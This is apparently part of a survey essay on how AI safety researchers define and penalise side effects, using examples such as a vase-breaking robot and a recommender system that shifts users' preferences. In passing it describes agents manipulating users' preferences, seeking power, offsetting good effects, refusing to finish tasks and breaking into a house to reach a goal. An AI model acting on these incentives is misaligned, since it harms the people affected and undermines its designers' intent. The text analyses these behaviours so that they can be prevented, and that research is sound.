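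### Guarantees, tests and new settings

Schimpf and Fluri took part in the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and published their criticism in May 2022. After months of discussion, they realised they were confused about how AUP and similar methods could solve problems outside gridworlds. They proposed three requirements that a method must meet to work in the real world.

Before an agent first acts in the real world, the method's designers should state which kinds of side effect it is guaranteed to prevent and under what conditions. Schimpf and Fluri reason that every agent has a first contact with the world, that no test environment contains everything in the world, and that even a simple errand can end in disaster. For example, a robot fetching coffee might trample a small child. Letting an earlier version of the agent practise first doesn't help, because that version also has a first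 contact. A penalty that the agent has to learn by exploring therefore comes too late to prevent harm during that first contact.

The method should also work when the agent sees only part of its surroundings and small errors grow quickly. Schimpf and Fluri point out that even an agent that fully understood human values would cause side effects it could not foresee. Inaction rollouts make this worse because errors accumulate with each simulated step. Schimpf and Fluri consider the future-task method the most vulnerable to this problem because it has to simulate the world without the agent from the beginning.

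Finally, the method should allow large impacts that are good. Schimpf and Fluri imagine a well-intentioned AI that must stop others from building a dangerous one. Their deliberately simplified example is melting all the world's GPUs, the processors on which AI systems run. They concede that how much this requirement matters depends on whether people will want one AI to protect them from others.

| Requirement | Relative reachability | AUP | Future tasks |
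|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees before first use | No | Partly: some results on choosing a safe strength and on convergence | No |
| Partial observability and chaos | No | No, though a value function that the agent can learn may be enough | No |
| Room for good high-impact actions | No, though the baseline makes a difference | No | No |

Schimpf and Fluri examined three of about ten existing approaches and ran no experiments to support their judgements. Their objections to the learning phase and to rollouts follow from how the methods work, but their expectation that no existing method can feasibly meet all three requirements is a conjecture.

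The requirement for guarantees is the most direct reason a definition is needed, because designers can't state which kinds of side effect a method prevents without some account of what a side effect is. Nayebi's theorems, for instance, guarantee a low penalty, but they don't guarantee that the agent will leave a vase intact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers formal guarantees on how often violations occur, but these cover side effects only if somebody has defined them as violations.

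Researchers have judged success without a general definition of side effects by deciding separately for each environment what counts as damage. In the box puzzle it is a box stuck in a corner, and in SafeLife it is a change to the green cells. These local definitions are clear enough to show that one agent does better than another. But nobody knows what corresponds to a green cell in a hospital or a company's accounts, so a good score in SafeLife is weak evidence about either. Researchers therefore most need a general definition when they want to apply a result to a new setting.

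### Learning from feedback instead

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose that the agent learn what to avoid from people's reactions. This is one of their two remedies for side effects that the designers' model leaves out. Feedback has an advantage over a fixed penalty because people can react to cases nobody anticipated and make trade-offs that would be hard to write down. For example, a user might accept some dirt on a rug if the clean route took the robot ten times as long.

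*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives some support for using feedback. It tested AI agents that work on shared software and can do each other favours, some of which risk harming a team that isn't present. Penalising such harm reduced its rate in these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The paper then tested an automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier edits. One version listed the changed files, and another identified the exact code that had broken a test. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.

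However, the check recognised harm because programmers had already written tests for it. It is an example of a local definition, so it does not show that an agent can do without a definition. When people give the feedback, they supply the standard, and each person may apply it differently.

Feedback also comes too late to prevent the first irreversible mistake, unless people approve each action beforehand. A commenter on Schimpf and Fluri's post suggested that an agent should stop and ask whenever its task seemed to require a large side effect. The supervisor could then allow the side effect by adding it to the objective. The reply was that almost every decision rules something out, so a cautious agent would refer nearly everything to its supervisor. The supervisor would also have to understand the agent's plan. The commenter then proposed that the agent learn to predict the supervisor's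 answers and act alone when it was confident. The reply was that confidence is hard to interpret, because it falls as the number of reasonable options rises.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses continuing to study human preferences as a possible remedy for objectives that designers fix in advance. The alternative it discusses is to limit what the agent can do, for example by stopping its training early, which also limits how useful it can be. This is a good reason to collect feedback, which can reduce harm without a definition. But checking whether the agent has learned the right lesson still requires a standard that doesn't come from the method under test, so the third premise holds in a weaker form. For one familiar setting, a list of damages or a panel of careful judges may be enough.

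### Requirements in place of a definition

In 2018 Turner tried an intermediate approach, listing sixteen requirements that any good measure of impact should meet. For instance, the measure should work with any goal and in any computable environment, and give the same result however the agent represents the world. It should penalise impacts in proportion to their size and irreversibility. A plan should also remain low in impact if someone switches the agent off halfway through. Turner compared a plan that fails this requirement to juggling bombs, which is safe only while the juggler continues.

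Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a shorter list, in which a penalty should cover only effects unnecessary for the objective, exclude events the agent did not cause, be larger for irreversible effects, and keep growing as those effects accumulate. Turner objected that the word "unnecessary" hid most of the difficulty. He also doubted that an agent could divide the world into separate "effects" without knowing what people value.

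Lists like these make disagreements easier to see, but they don't explain why the requirements belong together or how to resolve conflicts between them. Turner later withdrew his endorsement of this way of grading measures and tried to identify the concept behind it.

In 2019 Turner argued that an event has an impact on somebody when it changes how well they can get what they want, and that researchers had been wrong to think of impact mainly as change in the state of the world. A $20,000 bonus is just as important to someone whether or not they know what physical objects are made of. Being locked in a room can be a disaster even though hardly any object has changed. He thought that the phrase "side effect" and the constant use of vases as examples encouraged people to look for changes in objects. His argument supports the demand for a clear concept, but suggests that "side effect" may be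 the wrong one to start with.

By 2020 Turner was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Developers are tempted to skip safety measures that slow a system down, and the first developer to set the penalty too weak, or leave it out, could undo everyone else's caution. He valued the research mainly for deconfusion, some alignment researchers' term for becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. People used to argue about whether AI systems would seek power by pointing out that chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet. With a formal definition of power, they can instead ask whether most reward functions lead an optimal agent to states where it has a lot of power.

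Matthew Barnett, in *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, also lists deconfusion among the benefits. He found it especially helpful to distinguish a change in the world from a change in what people can do. He raises two objections: nothing shows that this concept should be clarified before others, and almost any research could be said to reduce confusion. He answers that the work draws attention to avoiding catastrophes and has made demonstrable progress. These points justify the research but don't show that it should take priority.

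Turner's experience also complicates the claim that the definition has to come first. He said that trying to remove the flaws in AUP had taught him how incentives to seek power can enter a design meant to exclude them, so his clearer account of impact came partly from trying to fix a flawed penalty. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* similarly suggests that researchers may find it easier to develop ideas about side effects in simplified settings and generalise them later. A definition more plausibly has to come first in the justification of a method, though researchers may well discover it last.

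### Defining side effects without listing human values

One of Turner's sixteen requirements was that a measure should not depend on human values. An impact penalty is most useful if the attempt to give an AI the right values has failed, and a penalty that relies on the same attempt is likely to fail too. He added that a reliable measure of bad impact would already solve the larger problem, because a designer could reverse its sign and have the agent maximise the result, which would make the agent pursue what people want.

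Krakovna thought this requirement was too strict because randomly chosen goals in the real world would mostly concern things like the positions of air molecules. She proposed the more modest test of whether an impact measure is easier to design than a general method for learning values. As evidence that it might be, she pointed to an algorithm that learns what to leave alone by examining the starting state. For example, if a vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

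Vaniver, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, made a more general objection. Dividing a problem is useful only if researchers can solve one part without relying on the other, and Vaniver did not think that impact could be separated from the rest of alignment. Even an accurate measure of impact won't protect anyone if the goal is badly wrong, because the agent will accept a large, correctly estimated penalty for an even larger imaginary benefit. In the vase world, for example, with $\lambda = 1$ and the ordinary AUP penalty, walking is worth about 7.7 and rushing about 4.1. If the designer mistakenly sets the reward for position 4 at 10 instead of 1, walking is worth about 80.6 and rushing about 85.1, so the robot rushes and breaks the vase although the penalty is unchanged.

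Vaniver also thought relative reachability had made clear how much the description of the world must already reflect human values. Counting states is meaningful only if the states distinguish the things people care about. Even very general statements of the idea depend on human values in this way. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of a low-impact AI told to paint all cars pink, which should not use self-replicating machines that keep multiplying afterwards. To state the principle more abstractly, it describes the universe as divided into variables, but people choose those variables. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* makes a related point about outer alignment, the task of giving an AI an objective that captures what people want. For that purpose, an impact measure would have to cover nearly everything people might care about, and it is then unclear what the measure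 adds.

These objections apply most strongly to a penalty, because an agent has to compute it. A definition can refer to human values without listing them, just as "the heaviest stone on the beach" identifies a stone that nobody has weighed. Turner and colleagues' definition does this by referring to value lost under the true reward function, whatever that function turns out to be.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the same approach for a different purpose. They treat the true reward as random, because a designer who hasn't had time to write down their preferences is uncertain how to specify them. They then define a baseline value, which is the value if nobody deployed the agent, and an orthogonal value, which is the value expected from a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world in a random state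 at every step. Performance below the baseline is detrimental, and it is more catastrophic the further it falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value. They interpret this fall as the agent undoing the benefits of past human activity.

The vase world shows how this differs from Turner and colleagues' definition. Suppose again that the owner gains $w$ for every step at which the vase is intact. Starting from position 1, the rush yields $8.1 + 1.9w$, and the baseline of having no robot yields $10w$. If $w$ is 0.3, the broken vase is a negative side effect by Turner and colleagues' definition, since walking would have been better. By Marklund and colleagues' definition, the robot's performance is still beneficial, because it yields 8.67 and the baseline yields 3. It becomes detrimental only when $w$ exceeds 1.

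If $w$ is 1.5 and orthogonal value is taken as the value of a uniformly random state, the rush takes the owner about four fifths of the way from baseline value to orthogonal value. The loss is this large because the vase is most of what the owner cares about in this world. Both definitions refer to the same unknown preferences, but one evaluates a particular loss and the other evaluates the robot's performance as a whole, so a definition can also be wrong for its purpose.

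Some researchers hope that this indirect approach will help agents as well as the people who evaluate them. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described the study of side effects as a minimalistic form of value alignment, because a general rule such as having a low impact may be easier to capture than all of human values. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* similarly suggests that it may be difficult to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, but more feasible to ensure that it can still pursue that goal later.

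The fourth premise is therefore right about stating a definition, but applying one requires an evaluator to make assumptions about which preferences are plausible. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the range of plausible preferences is hard to specify. They regard existing penalties as reasonably insensitive to that range, but they have not derived any of those penalties from their definition. They also warn that a formal account of how an agent should behave doesn't show how to train an agent to behave that way.

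## What makes an effect a side effect

Turner and colleagues' definition identifies negative side effects by the value they destroy. It doesn't specify which of an agent's effects, good or bad, are side effects.

The broadest definition comes from research on planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a stated goal. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Toryn Klassen, Sheila McIlraith and Christian Muise define a side effect as any change in the real world that results from carrying out a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. They specify the real world because a plan can cause changes that an inaccurate model fails to predict. Krakovna's definition is narrower, covering only disruptions that are unnecessary for the objective. In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, Ashton (2022) defines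 a side effect as an effect that the agent neither intended nor needed as a means to something it intended.

### Ashton's argument from medicine and law

Ashton objected that "side effect" has no agreed definition, and warned that calling a harm a side effect implicitly lowers responsibility for it. He wanted a definition that computer scientists could share with the rest of society. Klassen and colleagues cite Ashton and concede that their own notion of a side effect may not match everyday use.

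Ashton begins with medicine, quoting a definition of a side effect as a reaction "secondary to the intended therapeutic effect". Applying this definition requires knowing what the treatment is for. Hair growth is a side effect of a drug taken for high blood pressure, but it is the intended effect when someone takes the same drug for baldness. Ashton concludes that an algorithm has side effects only relative to a known purpose, and that someone also has to map the relevant causes and effects.

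Ashton based his definition of purpose on the Model Penal Code, a template for American states' criminal laws. Under the code, people act purposefully when causing the result is their "conscious object". In law and philosophy, anyone who intends a result also intends whatever has to happen first, provided that they cause it. Ashton calls this the omelette requirement, since a cook can't claim to have intended the omelette but not the broken eggs. He thought the requirement was particularly relevant to machine learning, where designers supply an objective and the system finds its own way of reaching it.

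Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot for an omelette for a guest. There are no eggs in the house, so the robot forces the neighbour's door and takes some. It hurries back and knocks over a vase. In this causal graph, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

```
robot's policy --> door forced --> eggs fetched --> eggs broken --> omelette --> guest fed
      |
      +----------> vase knocked over
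```

Ashton's procedure sorts these effects as follows:

1. List the outcomes that the policy is intended to bring about. Here the only one is the omelette.
2. Add every intermediate outcome that they require. Following the arrows back from the omelette gives the broken eggs, the fetched eggs and the forced door.
3. Count everything else that depends causally on the policy as a side effect. That leaves the broken vase and the fed guest.

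Ashton adds that a side effect may fail to occur even when the intended outcome does. The robot could have made the omelette without breaking the vase, but not without breaking the eggs. Burning the omelette isn't a side effect either, because it is an intended outcome that went wrong. Ashton tentatively calls such failures adverse outcomes.

The second step depends on what "require" means. The procedure works better if a means is anything that the chosen policy relied on, even if another policy would have avoided it. Otherwise, the forced door would be a side effect because the robot could have gone to a shop instead, and the robot's owner could use the excuse that the omelette requirement is supposed to rule out.

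Medicine is also a less settled guide than this argument suggests. In *What are Side Effects?*, Due (2023) points out that health authorities define the term differently, so a treatment's side effects can depend on whose definition is used. Due defines a side effect as an unintended effect that results from the treatment's causal capacities. If a branch falls on a patient who has just taken a pill, the injury is unintended, but it doesn't result from the pill's causal capacities. A similar test might exclude the butterfly's effect on the weather, because no stable relationship connects wingbeats with storms.

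Calling something a side effect reduces the blame for it but doesn't remove it. Ashton uses the Model Penal Code's four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The robot forced the door on purpose. It broke the vase knowingly if it was almost certain that hurrying would break it, and recklessly if it foresaw the danger and hurried anyway. If its model contained no vase, the only charge left is negligence, which applies when a reasonable person would have foreseen the accident and which fits the designer better than the robot.

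### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the three definitions to the omelette, the vase, the neighbour's door and a further case, in which a charity has a robot build a house and the family that moves in has a better life.

| Effect | Change not prescribed by the goal | Disruption unnecessary for the objective | Neither intended nor a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs broken for the omelette | Side effect | Not a side effect | Not a side effect |
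| Vase knocked over by hurrying | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect |
| Neighbour's door forced to get eggs | Side effect | Side effect only if the robot could have got eggs another way | Not a side effect |
| Family's better life in the new house | Side effect | Unclear | Depends on whose purpose counts |

Calling the broken eggs a side effect does little harm in planning, though it seems odd. The simplest method that Klassen and colleagues mention is to look for a plan that reaches the goal while changing as few facts as possible. Such a planner would still break the eggs, because it can't make an omelette otherwise. The requirement to reach the goal thus permits the necessary effects that Krakovna's definition excludes from side effects with the word "unnecessary".

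The definitions agree about the vase only because of where it stands. If it blocks a narrow doorway and the robot smashes it to get through, breaking it is a means, so it no longer counts as a side effect by Ashton's definition. Krakovna's definition has a different difficulty. In the eight-state world, the robot can reach position 4 without breaking the vase, so the breakage is unnecessary if the objective is simply to arrive. But if the objective is to maximise discounted reward, every optimal policy rushes, so the breakage is necessary and the standard example of a side effect would not count as one. Krakovna's definition therefore needs an objective that the agent can achieve to different degrees, and someone must decide how much delay is acceptable.

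The forced door is the hardest case for Ashton's definition. The designer never imagined it and would certainly want to prevent it, but under the definition it isn't a side effect, because the robot forced the door to achieve its goal. A court might well accept this classification, since using a harm as a means is worse than causing it by accident. But in a safety guarantee it would be misleading, because a method that prevented every side effect in Ashton's sense could still let the robot break into houses to achieve its goal.

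In the house example, whether the family's better life is a side effect depends on whose purpose counts, the robot's or the charity's. If the robot's goal is only that the house should stand, the better life is an additional effect, and therefore a side effect. If the charity's purpose counts, the better life is the intended outcome and the house is a means to it. Krakovna's definition could support either answer. The better life is unnecessary for the task, since the robot could finish the house and keep the family out, but few people would call it a disruption. The choice matters because an agent that minimised every change its goal didn't prescribe would have a reason to lock the family out, which would be offsetting, as when the robot puts a rescued vase back on the belt. Ashton's definition avoids this problem only if somebody tells the agent why the charity wanted a house.

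### What a trained system could intend

The phrase "conscious object" is hard to apply to a neural network. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention without mentioning consciousness. Their definition requires a utility for each outcome and the probabilities that the agent assigns to different causal models of its situation. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have had no reason to act if the result had been guaranteed anyway.

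Let $O_a$ be the value that a variable $O$ takes if the agent performs action $a$. In the simplest case, the agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a)\right] \le \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[U(a') \text{ with } O \text{ fixed at } O_a\right]$$

where $a'$ ranges over a chosen set of alternatives. In other words, once $O$ is guaranteed to have the value that $a$ would give it, some other action is at least as good. In the general case $O$ may be a group of variables, provided that no smaller part of the group would be enough.

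In the eight-state world, the robot doesn't intend to break the vase, because rushing from position 2 would still be better than walking if the vase were going to break anyway. It does intend to be at position 4 after the next step, because it would have no reason to rush if it were going to be there whatever it did. When the vase blocks a doorway, the robot intends to break it, because it would have no reason to smash the vase if it were already broken.

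These results depend on which variables the model contains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before reaching the five. If the model has a single variable for the man's death, the person at the lever intends him to die. If it has separate variables for the collision and the death, they intend only the collision, because that is what stops the trolley. Similarly, if the robot's model has separate variables for whether the neighbour's door opens and whether the lock is damaged, the robot intends only for the door to open. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the agent can't even imagine one event without the other. Even so, whoever chooses the variables has a lot of influence over which effects count as intended.

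The definition can also give a strange result when an agent values both a means and its consequence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who wants good grades and the job that follows from them. The house example has the same structure. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for the house and 10 for the family's better life, which depends entirely on the house, and loses 1 point for building. Building is then worth 19. If the better life were guaranteed, not building would be worth only 10, so the robot would still build. If the house were guaranteed, the better life would follow and not building would be worth 20, so the robot wouldn't build. By this definition, the robot intends the house but not the better life, although half of its reward comes from the better life. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct the student's case by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates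 the grades from what she values in them.

Everyday judgements may not settle such cases either. Some experiments are often taken to show that people are more likely to call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is bad, though Scaife and Webber (2013) dispute this interpretation in *Intentional side-effects of action*. If the interpretation is correct, the popular concept that Ashton hoped to match mixes intention with value, so no purely causal definition will reproduce it.

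### Incentives to control and incentives to affect

Researchers often can't tell what a trained system believes or values, but they can study what its objective gives it a reason to do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains that this approach assumes only that the system is capable enough to find what helps it. The paper defines a control incentive by imagining that one variable took the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. The agent has an incentive to control that variable if, for every optimal policy, this change would alter its expected utility.

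One example is a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She has an incentive to control attendance, because her decision affects attendance, which affects the results. She has no incentive to control student illness, which her decision can't influence, or the reviews of her latest paper, which don't affect the results. In a causal graph, a control incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

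Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this an instrumental control incentive and adds the concept of an impact incentive. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy can move it more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. The causal diagram needs only a path of arrows from the decision to the variable and one from the decision to the utility, which may bypass the variable.

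If the kitchen robot's utility depends only on the omelette, then under the graph the robot can have an incentive to control the door and the eggs, but only an impact incentive for the vase and the guest. A variable that the agent has an incentive to affect but not to control is therefore a close formal counterpart of a side effect in Ashton's sense. Control incentives also fit the house example better than the definition of intention does. The robot's utility would fall from 19 to 9 if the family's life stayed as it would have been without the house, so the robot has an incentive to control the family's life, even though it doesn't formally intend to improve it.

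The graph can rule an incentive out, but it can't show that one exists or how strong it is. The result also depends on what the modeller treats as the agent. Carey gives the example of a system that learns Q-values and always picks the action with the highest Q-value. If the modeller treats the whole system as an agent seeking reward, it can have an incentive to control its future state. That influence becomes a side effect if the modeller treats only the part that picks the action as the agent. The system is the same in both cases, and Carey warns that its harmful influence may still be finely tuned to the objective. A graph without a control incentive is therefore weak evidence of safety unless there is a good reason for drawing it that way.

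### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use causal graphs to remove an incentive during training. They are concerned with what they call delicate parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer marks these parts as $Z$ and chooses a default action $\bar{a}$. The agent then evaluates each action $a$ by

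$$U(a) \text{ with } Z \text{ fixed at } Z_{\bar{a}}$$

This is the utility the action would bring if the delicate variables developed as they would have under the default. The agent can still affect $Z$ in reality, but doing so does not increase this utility.

In one of their examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can use it only after pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as though the person will stay on the path. The short way is then worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way round. Similarly, if the designer had marked the neighbour's door as delicate, the kitchen robot would have planned as though the door would stay shut, and would have had to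 get its eggs elsewhere.

However, the designer has to mark the door in advance, which is impossible for a means that nobody foresaw. The method also doesn't protect a vase that merely stands near the route. The vase's condition doesn't affect the robot's reward, so the robot still rushes even when the calculation holds that condition constant.

The agent may also take advantage of harm it didn't plan. If the person on the path falls into the river by accident, the agent updates its view of the situation and takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of adaptation desirable in many cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to pull the person out.

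Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a system to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling. To test what happens without stability, they simulated a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earned a reward for each click, and users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Farquhar and colleagues marked the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, since they thought it acceptable to win loyalty by recommending well.

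They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed by default. One simulated a recommender that chose articles at random, another applied a simple rule for how tastes change, and the third held preferences at their starting values. All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, even when the recommender chose at random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes whether or not it gains from doing so. Farquhar and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise them. They acknowledge that proving a system is stable seems hard.

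The default action is another baseline that somebody has to choose. Experiments alone can't show what would have followed from it beyond a single time step, so designers have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

According to Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, an agent with an impact measure tries to avoid change, while an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to cause it. Carey uses a recommender to show when each is appropriate. If the recommender might manipulate its users, a path-specific objective removes its reason to do so and leaves people free to discover new interests. If other people's posts might draw users into extremism, an impact measure is more suitable, because it gives the recommender a reason to suppress those posts.

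An impact measure makes the agent's utility depend on the variable that the agent is supposed to leave alone. Carey points out that this creates an instrumental control incentive where there may have been none. A penalty for changes in people's opinions can therefore give the recommender a reason to steer those opinions back towards the baseline, much as a penalty led the restaurant agent to take away the sushi.

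## What makes a side effect negative, and for whom

Amodei and colleagues treated avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other parties, because a side effect that everyone likes needs no remedy. But relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent can still do. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* that this can miss effects on others. A tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still use it later, but shorter people can't. Keeping a screwdriver after finishing a job may be convenient for a robot but inconvenient for everyone else who needs one. Klassen and colleagues conclude that whether a side effect is negative often depends on the agents it affects, so a planner should consider what those agents can still do.

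### Goals that others can no longer reach

Klassen and colleagues work on planning problems in which the program knows exactly what each action does. A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan and can't reach it afterwards. Suppose $H$ is a list of pairs, each consisting of a goal $g$ and an agent $i$ that might pursue it. The score of a plan $\pi$ is

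$$\sum_{(g,i) \in H} w(g,i)\ \mathbb{1}\left[\,i \text{ cannot reach } g \text{ after } \pi\,\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. With every weight $w$ set to 1, the score is the number of blocked goals. The weights can instead be the probabilities that agent $i$ acts next and wants $g$. The plan with the lowest score is then the one least likely to obstruct whoever comes next. Weights can also express how important it is to keep a goal available, even if nobody is likely to choose it.

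A plan has a policy side effect if it stops another agent from reaching a goal in the way that agent intended, even if another way remains. A goal side effect blocks every plan for reaching the goal, so it always involves policy side effects, but the reverse isn't true.

The main example is a robot truck that has to drive to a factory through an area where a beaver and a raccoon live. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and the animals can't enter an oily square. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. But the truck can clean up to three squares, and a planner that minimises blocked goals uses this to keep two of them within reach. In one such plan, the beaver can still get to the tree, and the raccoon can get to the fountain by a different route.

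A planner that minimises the number of changed facts changes 13, compared with 17 on the direct route, but all three goals are still out of reach. In another test problem, the ordinary plan changes six facts and blocks no goals, while the plan with the fewest changes alters two facts and blocks one goal. This is direct evidence that reducing an agent's impact on the world does not always reduce its impact on others.

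Considering other agents' goals takes more computation. Planning the truck's route took half a second when the planner ignored side effects and 38 seconds when it minimised blocked goals, because it then had to work out, in effect, how each animal would reach each goal. The method also looks only one goal ahead and assumes that the other agents wait until the truck has finished. It counts a goal that has become much harder to reach as fully available, although Klassen and colleagues mention that a variant could take this difficulty into account.

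The researchers wrote the lists of goals by hand. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* suggests that a planner could learn likely goals from data instead. Either way, Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list might disrupt goals that nobody listed.

### Rewarding an agent for what others can achieve

*Be Considerate* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where the agent doesn't start with a model of its actions. In the basic version, the agent finishes its task before anyone else acts. At every step it receives its own reward $r_1$ multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha_1$, and on reaching a final state $s'$ it also receives

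$$\gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a value function that somebody might have, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The value functions can belong to several people or represent uncertainty about one person's. They measure how well people will do given how they actually behave, which may be worse than the best they could do. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects matter.

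The sum is an average, so a large gain for some people can offset a loss for others. One alternative replaces the sum with the lowest $V(s')$ among the value functions that have nonzero probability. Another replaces each $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, the value before the agent acted. The agent then gets no credit for improvements but loses reward for making things worse.

The three formulas lead to different behaviour in a small example where an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the next player. With the average, the agent leaves the doll closer to most of the players. With the worst case, it leaves the doll where the furthest player's walk is as short as possible. With the formula that counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one player.

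The main experiments used a gridworld where agents collect wood and a hammer and then make a box in a factory. The factory has one key. In a version where two agents work at the same time, one follows a fixed routine, and the other learns and receives a share $\alpha_2$ of the first agent's reward at each step.

| Weight on the other agent | Learning agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
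|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the learning agent leaves with the key. It would lose 1 by returning the key and the other agent would gain 90, so even a tiny weight is enough to make it return it. When the weight is above 1, the learning agent lets the other use the key first, which changes who waits but not the total. When the agents work one after the other, a high enough weight leads the learning agent to carry extra materials to the factory for its successor, even though the successor could fetch them with no more effort.

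These rewards create undesirable incentives. Because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end, an agent may prefer never to finish. *Be Considerate* proves that an optimal agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish from any state. The loss-only formula also allows an agent to harm someone and then do them just enough good to make up for it. If each person has a single value function, breaking someone's vase and then giving them a compensating gift incurs no penalty.

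The method needs a realistic distribution over other people's value functions, and the paper leaves open where this would come from. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) uses a shortcut in which the agent estimates another's value by imagining what reward it would receive if the two swapped places. This works only to the extent that both find the same things rewarding. For example, a robot that gets no reward from flowers would not learn this way that trampling a flower bed is bad for someone who does.

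### Changes in what people know

An agent can also cause trouble without damaging any object, by changing what people know. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith introduced the term "epistemic side effects" in 2023 for unintended changes to agents' knowledge or beliefs. They also described a way for a reinforcement learning agent to avoid some of the negative ones.

Suppose a robot moves the vase to a cupboard while the owner is out. The owner can still put flowers in it, because some sequence of actions leads to the cupboard, so a count of blocked goals would be zero. But the owner believes the vase is on the table and will look for it there. A count of blocked plans would reflect this problem. So would a value function based on what the owner will actually do, because it would include the wasted search.

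More knowledge isn't always better. If a robot tidying a cupboard takes out a birthday present hidden inside and leaves it on the table, the child who sees it gains a true belief, but the parents' surprise is spoiled. A rule that only protected the accuracy of everyone's beliefs would allow this.

### Harm compared with another outcome

Someone can lose an option without being harmed. If the beaver never wants the wood, the oil takes away an option but doesn't affect how the beaver's life goes. Causal definitions of harm concern what actually happens to someone, so they need a comparison outcome to define "worse off".

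Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare the actual outcome with what would have happened under a default action $\bar a$. If the agent does $a$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is, in simplified notation,

$$h(a, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\ U(Y_{\bar a}) - U(y)\big) \mid a, y\right]$$

Here $U$ is the affected person's utility, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default would have produced in the same case, given everything we can infer about that case from the actual outcome. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents a benefit to one person from cancelling a harm to another.

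An example from Richens and colleagues shows how expected harm differs from average outcomes. Half of the patients with some disease die if untreated. The first treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. Both have a survival rate of 80%. But everyone who dies after the first treatment would have died without it, whereas half of those killed by the second would have lived. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from an agent's utility, so that it would choose the first treatment.

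Researchers running a trial cannot observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so computing the harm requires a causal model as well as survival rates. Two models that fit the same data can give different counts of harmed patients.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome whose utility for them is below the default, and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome. Under their definition of causation, an action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway by another route.

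The two approaches differ in the example of the vase and the cat. Suppose the owner cares only about whether the vase is intact in the evening. The default action is to do nothing, and the default utility is that of owning one intact vase.

| What the robot does | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the default utility |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a vase that would have survived | Harm | Harm |
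| Breaks a vase that the cat would have broken later | No harm | Harm |
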